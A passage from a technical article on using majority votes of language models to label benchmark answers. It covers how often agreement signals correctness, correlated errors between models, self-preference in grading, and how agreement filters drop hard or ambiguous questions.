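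On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1's samples reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of votes. The winning answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement votes (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%) and in 52% of all gpt-4.1's GPQA votes, so high agreement was hardly any evidence that an answer was correct.

Repeated samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often on the same questions, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%. For every model and prompt, answers with more agreement were more often correct, but the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 means the two always rise together.

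Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the winning answer kept the same content across the orderings on only 56% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. A benchmark builder can guard against this by shuffling the options between samples, so that a preference for one position shows up as disagreement.

The student-run design limits the study's conclusions. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or when the samples were drawn. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. The larger model's answers again matched each other more often, and both models got 48% of the questions right. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong reference answers, so a unanimous vote marked wrong could be right.

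The models' age is a bigger problem for applying the 48% figure today. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main study included no models trained to reason at length before answering. A much more accurate model can't have such a high error rate among its high-agreement answers. For example, if its majority votes are right on 95% of the questions and 90% of the questions reach the agreement threshold, at most 5 in 90 high-agreement answers (5.6%) are wrong. Ding tested newer models in a small check with 10 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

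More accurate models still tend to repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, cites tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, each worded several ways. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors were at least 80% consistent across the wordings. Roughly 6% of all answers were therefore consistently wrong, which would be a serious error rate in a benchmark's answer key.

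### When voting backfires

Bahuguna studied how often majority voting "backfires" on a question, meaning that a vote among 64 samples is less likely to be correct than a single sample. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with about 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

After exploring 47 questions, Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would backfire on at least a third of the other 151. Voting backfired on 60.3% of those questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% and 65.7%.

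Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can gain more on one question than it loses on several others. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and otherwise nearly always gives the same wrong answer. A vote lowers its chance of being correct to almost zero, a loss of about 10 points. On another question, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote over many samples raises its chance of being correct to nearly 100%, a gain of almost 60 points. It would take about six losses of 10 points to cancel that gain.

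The backfire rate is therefore less serious for an answer key than it sounds, because a single sample would probably have been wrong on many of these questions too. It is more worrying that the winning answer was often wrong even when most samples agreed. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was correct on 52.5% of the questions. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half of the samples agreed. Llama was barely better than guessing on this benchmark, so its result is weak evidence about stronger models.

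### Majority labels against computed labels

The GPQA results depend on an answer key that people wrote. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating both the questions and the answers with programs. A program simulates a simple scene, such as a shell game, renders it as a video and records every event, so it can compute the correct answer to a question like where the ball ended up. This method is much stronger than an execution check on the clinic programs, which had to interpret a table someone else had made.

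The researchers trained two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on such videos. The models answered each question eight times, and the researchers compared the majority answer with the computed answer for 7,420 sets of eight answers.

| Result of the vote | Share of all sets |
|---|---|
| Majority answer wrong | 52.5% |
| Correct option chosen at least once, but lost | 26.3% |
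| All eight answers the same and wrong | 14.8% |

The cases in the last two rows are also included in the first. Even a rule requiring unanimity would have accepted the 14.8%. The majority was wrong on 48.2% of the larger model's sets and 56.8% of the smaller model's.

These rates are probably higher than a benchmark builder would see, because the models are small and the training system favours questions they sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. But the labels come from the same simulation as the videos, so a faulty human answer key can't explain the result.

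### Where voting works

Voting removes random slips, such as a dropped digit or a misread number, on problems that a model usually solves correctly. The gains that Wang and colleagues found come from removing these slips. On MultiArith, an easy arithmetic benchmark, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 94.7% to 99.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose for all four model families they tested, although the weakest gained only 3.2 points.

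The form of the answer also affects how well agreement predicts correctness. Wrong votes on a four-option question can fall on only three answers, so they are more likely to match than wrong numerical answers, which can vary widely. In Ding's data, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on four-option GPQA for every model and prompt. Data-analysis questions often have numerical answers too, which should make agreement more informative, except where a trap such as the clinic's blanks can lead many samples to the same wrong number.

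Voting can also produce useful training data when many of its labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (P., 2026) reports that randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of a model's training update intact, because the errors cancelled out across questions. Flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed that direction. Random errors in an answer key don't cancel out this way, because each one leaves a question with the wrong answer.

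The main problem with majority voting for benchmark builders is that it is least reliable on hard questions, and builders usually want questions that are hard for current models. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

The correct answer is often among the samples even when it loses the vote. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that, for small open-weight models, always picking the correct answer when it appeared among four samples would beat majority voting by 18 points on JEEBench, 12 on MATH-500 and 6 on GSM8K. When the samples disagreed, they had a model check the reasoning behind each answer. Using a stronger model raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points over the vote, but using the original model lowered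 it by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

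## Voting across different models and the errors they share

A model that counts blank cells as zero will probably do so again, so drawing more samples from it rarely helps. Many benchmark builders therefore ask several models from different companies and store the most common answer. They expect models with different designs and training data to make different mistakes, so two models should seldom give the same wrong answer.

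Some evidence supports voting across different models. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that mixing small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for voting across models and says its success depends mainly on their errors being uncorrelated.

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* depends heavily on frontier models not all making the same mistake. It argues that if one of its model-written reference answers were wrong, at least one of these models would have given a different answer.

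### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, such as "the mean recorded wait is 24 minutes". The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim at a rate of p₁ × p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' errors:

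shared error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

To derive the formula, we score each model 1 for every false claim it accepts and 0 for every one it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models accept, so the average product is the shared error rate. The covariance of the scores is this average minus p₁p₂. It also equals r times the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula.

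The shared error rate can't exceed the smaller of the two models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, because every false claim that both models accept is one that the more accurate model accepts. It also can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, which only matters if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

For error rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is about 0.065, which gives these results:

| Error correlation | Both models accept the false claim | Share of the better model's errors that the other model rejects |
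|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The shared error rate can therefore vary tenfold while both models' accuracies stay the same, so a builder who knows only those accuracies can't tell which row applies.

### Nine judges and about two votes

A similar calculation works for larger panels. If k votes all vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, their average is as variable as the average of this many independent votes:

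effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven companies was worth. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges would have been worth 1.96. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

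All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The accuracy figures imply that the judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. They were unanimous on 319 items in total, so if a benchmark builder had kept only the unanimous answers, about 9% of the answer key would have been wrong.

Some of those errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators had disagreed, where the majority label may not be the only reasonable one. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the reference labels are much less disputable, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, even though its majority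 vote was right 92.7% of the time.

Changing how the votes were counted hardly helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error patterns from the votes alone. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A third method, which used the correlations, did better on one dataset but worse than a simple vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

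The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in another. This is much more often than the pairwise correlations would suggest.

Adding models to check an existing answer key has the same problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked a set of labels, and 26% of the invalid labels were missed by all 14. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. Model validators agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. Since most pairs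 were sound, a validator could get a high agreement rate by almost always accepting the intended label. These results are strong evidence against the ERI argument that some frontier model would expose a wrong reference answer.

### The same wrong answer

When a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would at least alert the benchmark's builder to a possible error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. The study used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, HELM with 71 models and Hugging Face with 349.

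On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features of a pair of models that predicted more agreement on wrong answers:

- **The same company.** This added 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face.
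- **The same base architecture.** This added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, while HELM had too little information to test it.
- **Similar size.** Agreement on Hugging Face fell as the difference in size grew.
- **Higher accuracy.** On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, and there was a further increase when both models were accurate.

The last result is the most troublesome for benchmark builders, who want accurate models to write their answer keys. Models with no obvious connection can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

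A tempting wrong option can lead many models to the same wrong answer even without shared training, just as people who don't know an answer favor some options over others. Some apparent shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of the examples in a hallucination-detection task. When human adjudicators reviewed the conflicts, both models' measured accuracy rose.

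*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more agreement between models. The study tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

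Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average score across all 15 was only about 0.75. A builder without an answer key may not know which model is best, so voting could still be better than picking one at random. Weak models such as Command R, which scored 0.577, had the same vote as strong ones, so a vote among only the strongest four might have done better.

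The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is almost no evidence of what the models know.

All the models failed the same five questions, but some of these questions were unfair. One depended on a document that the models didn't receive, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested legal doctrine. A question that only one model answered correctly had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Benchmark builders should therefore check a question that every model fails before concluding that the models share a misconception.

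With these measurements and the earlier formula, a benchmark builder can estimate the share of stored answers that are wrong after keeping only the questions on which two models agree. The two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 3.1% of the questions if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for 1.9% of all questions. They are both right on 88.1%. The builder therefore keeps 90% of the questions, and 2.1% of the stored answers are wrong.

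That is less than half the better model's 5% error rate, so the second model is worth having. But a builder who assumed that the models erred independently and chose randomly among three wrong options would have expected an error rate of 0.2%, about a tenth of the real one.

### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims from five datasets. For this comparison they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of using its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs.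 With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 8.4%), although their error correlation was again lower.

This can happen because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared error in these data, and the rest depends on how accurate the models are. Suppose a builder pairs a model that has a 5% error rate with another from the same family that has a 10% error rate. With a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives shared errors on 2.9% of the false claims. Replacing the second model with one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new model's error rate is 15%, the shared error rate is still 2.8%.

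Some of the least accurate models in the study were the only members of their families, so they appeared only in the mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, they found no difference with the second type of probe (8.4% for both kinds of pair) and still found a fall of about one point with the first. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring a particular pair on questions with known answers therefore makes more sense than relying on the companies' names.

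Studies of written verdicts also found only a weak family effect among strong models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). On RewardBench, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini judges. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

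### A blinded check of consensus labels

Few benchmark builders compare their models' consensus with labels from a person who hasn't seen it. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAUSALVERIFY* for a benchmark about causal analysis in economics. Four models voted on which family of statistical methods each of 259 papers used. One human annotator then labelled 30 of the papers from the original PDFs, without seeing the votes or the resulting labels.

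| Result of the four-model vote | Papers | Human label matched |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 4 | 4 |
| Three agreed | 5 | 5 |
| Two agreed and the other two differed from each other | 16 | 9 |
| Tie or four-way split, so no label | 5 | – |

The consensus matched the single annotator's label on all nine papers where at least three models agreed, but on only 56% of those where two votes were enough to win. That is a good reason to require more than a plurality, but nine papers is a small sample, and a true mismatch rate of up to about a third would still be compatible with it (at the 95% confidence level). The annotator could also have made mistakes. Because the researchers deliberately chose many papers with weak consensus, the overall match rate of 18 out of 25 labelled papers probably understates the quality of the full set.

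Three models voted on the direction of the effect that each paper reported, and they agreed less well with the human annotator on this than on the method. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for the direction and 0.61 for the method. Only 10 of the 21 consensus labels for direction matched the annotator's. In most of the mismatches, the consensus was "unclear" and the annotator had found a direction. The benchmark's builders therefore use these labels as a diagnostic, not to decide whether an analysis is correct.

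### Ways to expose a shared error

Two models that use the same method can make the same error. In an early CausalVerify test, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both estimated an effect as 5.075 when the reference was 1.428. Both had run a standard routine on a truncated range of the data, which left only about 21 effective observations. Six of the nine models tested got close enough to pass, so a larger vote might have found the right answer, but a benchmark builder who polled only GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model would have seen them agree on the wrong one.

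Solving the same problem by different methods makes such coincidences less likely, as the brute-force filter in UniCode did for programming problems. For the clinic, a builder could ask for one program that uses a built-in mean and another that divides the sum of the times by a count. If one returned 30 and the other 24, the builder would know that something needed a decision. This check fails if both programs first fill the blanks with zero.

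Identical wrong answers can also be a sign that the question left something out. On two later CausalVerify tasks, models from different companies returned identical estimates that didn't match the reference. The researchers concluded that their instructions hadn't specified a convention, and added it.

Gorbett and colleagues gave models complementary pairs of claims in which exactly one claim is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer.

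Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a false claim and its true counterpart, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10 pairs, the consistency check detects 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are wrong but consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

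On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. Without labels, the check could guarantee only that 2% to 11% was false. It would not catch the clinic programs' mistake if both models consistently accepted 24 and rejected 30. It also requires the pairs to be exact opposites, so a badly written pair can produce a false alarm.

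Two checks can catch the error in the clinic example without using a model, however many models made it. The first is to multiply the mean recorded wait by the number of recorded waits, which should give their total. The correct answer passes, because 30 × 8 = 240, but 24 fails, because 24 × 8 is only 192. The second is to delete the two blank rows and run each program again. A mean of the recorded times shouldn't change, but the faulty programs go from 24 to 30. For both checks, a person first has to decide that only recorded waits count.

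CausalVerify uses a stronger version of this idea for its main scores. It supplies fixed synthetic datasets and calculates each reference estimate with a statistical program that does not use any model's output. Of 426 model-written analyses that ran without crashing, 15.5% failed to produce an estimate close enough to the reference. But the builders still had to choose what to use as the reference. They first used the effect they had planted in the data, then switched to the estimate calculated from the data. The two differed by at least 10% in 58 of 100 scenarios. This switch and two other scoring changes reduced the failure rate from 56.1% to 15.5%.

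### Does a key favour the model that wrote it?

When a reference answer is wrong, any model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it, as in the clinic example. A model related to the one that wrote the answer is more likely to make that mistake.

Suppose an answer key has 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and two models each answer 900 questions correctly. One model is related to the model that wrote the key, and the other is not. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, the related model gives the key's wrong answer 30 times and the right answer 20 times, while the unrelated model gives the wrong answer 20 times and the right answer 30 times. Because right answers to these questions lose credit and matching wrong answers gain it, the related model scores 900 − 20 + 30 = 910 and the unrelated model scores 900 − 30 + 20 = 890. The errors in the key therefore create a gap of two percentage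 points between equally accurate models.

Kim and colleagues measured this most directly. They took the most accurate model from each of several companies, used its answers as the key, and compared the resulting scores with those from the original benchmark key. Each model's key inflated the scores of less accurate models, often most strongly for those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost points where they were right and the key was wrong. These lowered scores are a particular problem for a benchmark that people will use to measure later, better models.

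Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation from languages with relatively little training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, and all three translated them. When each model graded the translations of its own texts, it ranked itself first on average, 0.26 to 0.55 places higher than the other two ranked it. When a separate metric did the grading, the advantage was only 0.09 to 0.24 places, so much of the bias came from the grading. The study had no fixed answer key, and the researchers note that the bias is hard to measure for languages that all the models translate well. The results show that a model can gain an advantage merely by writing the questions, but the size of the effect may not carry over to data analysis.

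*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher grades to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral models didn't.

The reference designs for CausalVerify's analyses may favor Claude models, because agents based on Claude models drafted them. The researchers tested how much models improved when they received these designs instead of using their own. On the 23 original tasks, the share of correct results rose from 15.0% to 51.5%, and from 9.3% to 39.4% when the two Claude models were excluded. On the two newest tasks, the share rose from 1.1% to 28.6%, but without the Claude models it fell from 0.5% to zero. Most of the other models' programs failed to run on these harder tasks, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the Claude models were stronger or shared conventions with the agents that had written the references.

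*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found that models had no advantage on benchmarks generated by their own family. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models each generated a benchmark for spotting anomalies in text, and none of the four families came first on its own benchmark. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the highest score on the GPT benchmark. But the study measures bias by subtracting the average accuracy of all other models from that of the family that generated the benchmark, which mixes favouritism with ability. A weak family could benefit substantially from its own benchmark and still score below a stronger one.

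Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model's score under the model-written key with its score under an independently checked key. A benchmark builder can do the same on a sample of questions that experts have answered without seeing the key. Excluding the key-writing model's family from the ranking takes less work, but other accurate models may still gain points by repeating that model's mistakes.

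## Dropping questions without an agreed answer

Some votes produce a narrow winner or none, so the builder has to decide how much agreement a question needs to stay in the benchmark. Requiring more agreement usually lowers the answer key's error rate, but it also leaves fewer questions and removes some kinds of question far more often than others.

### What a stricter rule costs

Suppose five models each answer a benchmark builder's 1,000 candidate questions. This invented table sorts the questions by how the models voted. The builder can see only the first two columns. The last column includes ambiguous questions.

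| Votes | Questions | Winner right | Winner wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five match | 550 | 539 | 11 |
| Four match | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Three match | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Two match, the other three all differ | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| No single winner | 80 | – | – |

The three voting rules then give these answer keys:

| Rule | Questions kept | Wrong keys | Key error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 920 | 101 | 11.0% |
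| Strict majority | 820 | 56 | 6.8% |
| Unanimity | 550 | 11 | 2.0% |

Requiring a strict majority instead of a plurality removes 45 wrong answers and 55 right ones. Requiring unanimity removes another 45 wrong answers, but also another 225 right ones. A builder who can easily generate more questions with a model may accept that loss. One who paid experts to write the questions would do better to have a person review the 270 questions on which three or four models agreed.

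A stricter agreement rule lowers the answer key's error rate only if the questions it removes have a higher share of wrong answers than the ones it keeps. That is usually true, though Bahuguna's tests of Llama-3-8B were an exception.

### Measured trade-offs

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had the small model Qwen3-4B attempt each of 29,434 mathematics problems eight times. They counted a vote as usable if at least half the attempts gave the same answer. Overall, 9% of the problems had no usable vote, and the vote was right on 87% of the rest. The results were much worse on the 9,218 problems where the model was uncertain, meaning no answer came up more than six times. Of these, 28% had no usable vote, and the vote was right on 69% of the rest.

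Based on these figures, a builder who kept every usable vote would have about 26,900 questions, with 13% of the answers wrong. Requiring seven matching attempts out of eight would leave about 20,200 questions, with roughly 7% wrong. The stricter rule would remove about 2,100 wrong answers and 4,600 right ones.

*LLMs as a Jury* reports the same trade-off for a panel of four models from different companies:

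| Benchmark | Kept if three of four agree | Wrong among these | Kept if all four agree | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.2% | 1.5% | 85.0% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 71.8% | 11.2% | 53.4% | 7.5% |
| GPQA | 31.3% | 30.6% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.7% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 29.8% |

Keeping only the questions on which the panel is unanimous produces a nearly perfect answer key for MATH-500 and retains most of its questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the same rule discards half of the benchmark and still leaves three in ten of the remaining answers wrong. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro rows probably overstate the problem, because the panel's overall accuracy on them (37% and 46%) is far below what these models usually score.

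The study also ran the four models' programs on the same inputs. All four gave matching outputs on 147 of 164 coding problems, and 95.2% of these agreed programs passed the benchmark's tests. On the other 17 problems, programs with the most common outputs passed 52.9% of the time, so dropping those problems would discard about nine correct programs to remove eight wrong ones.

Repeated runs of a single model can be an even worse basis for dropping questions. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model sorted each student's answer into one of five categories ten times. Raising the required agreement between runs from 55% to 95% cut the share of answers it graded from 92.8% to 54%, while accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 64.1%. Slightly more than half of the discarded grades were correct.

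### InData: five programs and no dissent

InData, the data-analysis benchmark by K and colleagues, relies entirely on a strict agreement rule. The benchmark tests whether models can answer questions about a table using 100 fixed tools, without writing code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 3,416 candidate questions on 114 small tables from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and labelled each question easy, medium or hard.

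To get the reference answers, the researchers gave each question to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. Each model saw five rows of the table and wrote a Python function to compute the answer. The researchers ran each function on the whole file and dropped the question unless at least four functions returned a value and all the returned values were identical.

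| Difficulty | Before | After | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 587 | 484 | 82% |
| Medium | 569 | 369 | 65% |
| Hard | 2,260 | 1,210 | 54% |
| All | 3,416 | 2,063 | 60% |

Requiring unanimous answers magnifies small differences in difficulty. If five programs were each right 96% of the time, with independent errors, all five would be right on 82% of the questions. At 88% each, that falls to 53%. Real errors aren't independent, and InData's rule allows a crash, but a unanimity requirement can still remove many hard questions even when each model gets most of them right.

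K and colleagues describe a manual audit of some of the tools, but no human review of the questions or reference answers. They acknowledge that every reference answer comes from a model and that the filter may leave difficult questions underrepresented. The best evidence for the reference answers comes from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that did not vote. It matched them on 94.0% of the hard questions when it wrote code. This is only moderate support, because two of the five voters are also OpenAI models and gpt-oss-120b, like the voters, saw only five rows.

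Those five rows could cause the models to make the same error. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and ten of them use 999 to mean "not recorded". Five randomly chosen rows would include none of those ten about 95% of the time. All five models might then write code that averages the 999s as real measurements, and the question would pass with a wrong answer. A person who opened the full table would have a good chance of noticing the 999s.

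An ambiguous question can also pass if the models all read it the same way. One of the paper's sample hard questions asks for a ratio of water-use percentiles in 2018. The solver must first remove rows with unusually high groundwater depletion and then keep only countries whose 2018 rainfall was "below the '2018' median". The question doesn't specify whether to calculate that median before or after removing the rows. If the two medians lead to different answers, the key will contain the one that follows from the models' usual reading.

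The filter also raises scores. With code, gpt-oss-120b got 98.8% on the easy questions and 94.0% on the hard ones, a small gap given that the voters had failed to agree on nearly half of the hard candidates. If it had answered half of the discarded hard questions correctly, its score on all 2,260 hard candidates would have been about 74%. Nobody can calculate the true figure, because some of the discarded questions may have no right answer. K and colleagues point out that their filter favours solutions in code. The hard questions remain difficult in the tool-based task that InData is meant to measure, where the same model scored 69.6%.

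### Hard and ambiguous questions leave together

Models disagree about a question when it is difficult or when it has several reasonable readings. Benchmark builders want to keep the difficult questions and drop the ambiguous ones, but the votes don't distinguish between them.

Human review of DataGovBench, a benchmark from Fujitsu, provides evidence on what disputed questions look like. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,840 candidate questions about government datasets and then had four models answer them with code. They applied the reverse of InData's rule and removed the 114 questions (6%) on which all four models agreed, judging these too easy. Annotators with data-analysis experience then reviewed the other 1,726.

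| Annotators' decision | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped: needs outside information that is missing | 550 | 32% |
| Dropped: ambiguous | 354 | 21% |
| Dropped: answerable, but the answer is not useful | 611 | 35% |
| Kept, with corrections where needed | 211 | 12% |

No one could establish an answer for 52% of the disputed questions. A typical ambiguous question asked for "the year" when the table had one column for calendar years and another for fiscal years. A unanimity rule would have discarded all 1,726 disputed questions, including the 48% whose answer could be established, and kept the 114 easiest. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably agree more often. Some of the disagreement may also have been about formatting, because the researchers compared text answers by exact match.

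*CITBench* (Nan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about disputed questions, attributing the lack of agreement entirely to small ambiguities in the instructions rather than to limits in the models' ability. The benchmark asks models to clean, match and reshape tables. Six models attempt each candidate task, which stays if more than a third of them (at least three) produce the same table and at least one fails. Two different tables could therefore each get enough votes.

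Some of the excluded tasks were probably clear but difficult, because models often fail even on tasks that people consider clear. Three graduate students checked the accepted tasks for ambiguity and compared every reference table with the instructions cell by cell, and the best model in the main test still completed only 37% of the multi-step tasks.

The test scores are also lower than the filter would imply. If at least three of the six voting models had matched the reference table on every multi-step task, the six would average at least 50%. Nan and colleagues tested five of them, which completed between 21% and 37% of the tasks. Even a perfect score from the sixth would bring the average to only 43%. Perhaps the models worked under different conditions in the vote and the test, or the students changed many of the reference tables.

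Leaving out disputed questions can also make a set of labels look better than it is. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a vote among models to relabel a benchmark of medical calculations. The vote reached the required supermajority on 887 of 1,047 questions. The paper treats the other 160 as hard cases for which both the old and new labels are unreliable. It warns that the benchmark's true error rate could prove substantially higher once someone resolves them.

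### Putting some disputed questions back

Benchmark builders can recover some of the questions a vote removed by having people answer a random sample of them. *TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used three model-based agents: one reasoned in words, one worked through code without running it, and one ran code. If all three agreed, an annotator reviewed and corrected the answer. The researchers randomly selected 30% of the questions on which the agents disagreed, annotated them by hand and returned them to the dataset.

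To see how much this helps, suppose the agents agree on 600 of 1,000 questions and people answer 120 of the remaining 400. A model that is right on 95% of the agreed questions and 40% of the disputed ones would score 95% on the agreed questions alone, 86% on the 720 questions in the benchmark, and 73% on all 1,000.

If the builder marks which questions came from the sample, anyone can recover the 73% by counting each sampled question 3.33 times (1/0.3). This works because the sample is random. If annotators had instead picked the disputed questions they found most interesting, no weighting would restore the original mix. The method also requires the disputed questions to have answers, so the ambiguous ones need a separate count.

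### Filters that remove easy questions

DataGovBench and CITBench discard questions on which every model succeeds or agrees, and many other benchmarks do something similar. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) keeps the 1,696 of its 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models answered wrongly. For *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), people wrote questions about Korean culture and supplied answers with sources, and a question qualified only if at least one of four strong models failed it.

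Such filters make a benchmark more useful for comparing strong models, but they tend to raise the share of reference answers that are wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer looks difficult because correct answers are marked wrong, so the filter keeps it. If 2% of OpenTWBench's original 2,665 reference answers were wrong, and none of those wrong answers was given by all seven models, every faulty question would survive the filter and the error rate among the remaining 1,696 would be 3.1%.

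Manual review can catch some of these faulty questions. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, tested 2,200 candidate questions on four models and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly, including 147 that all four missed.

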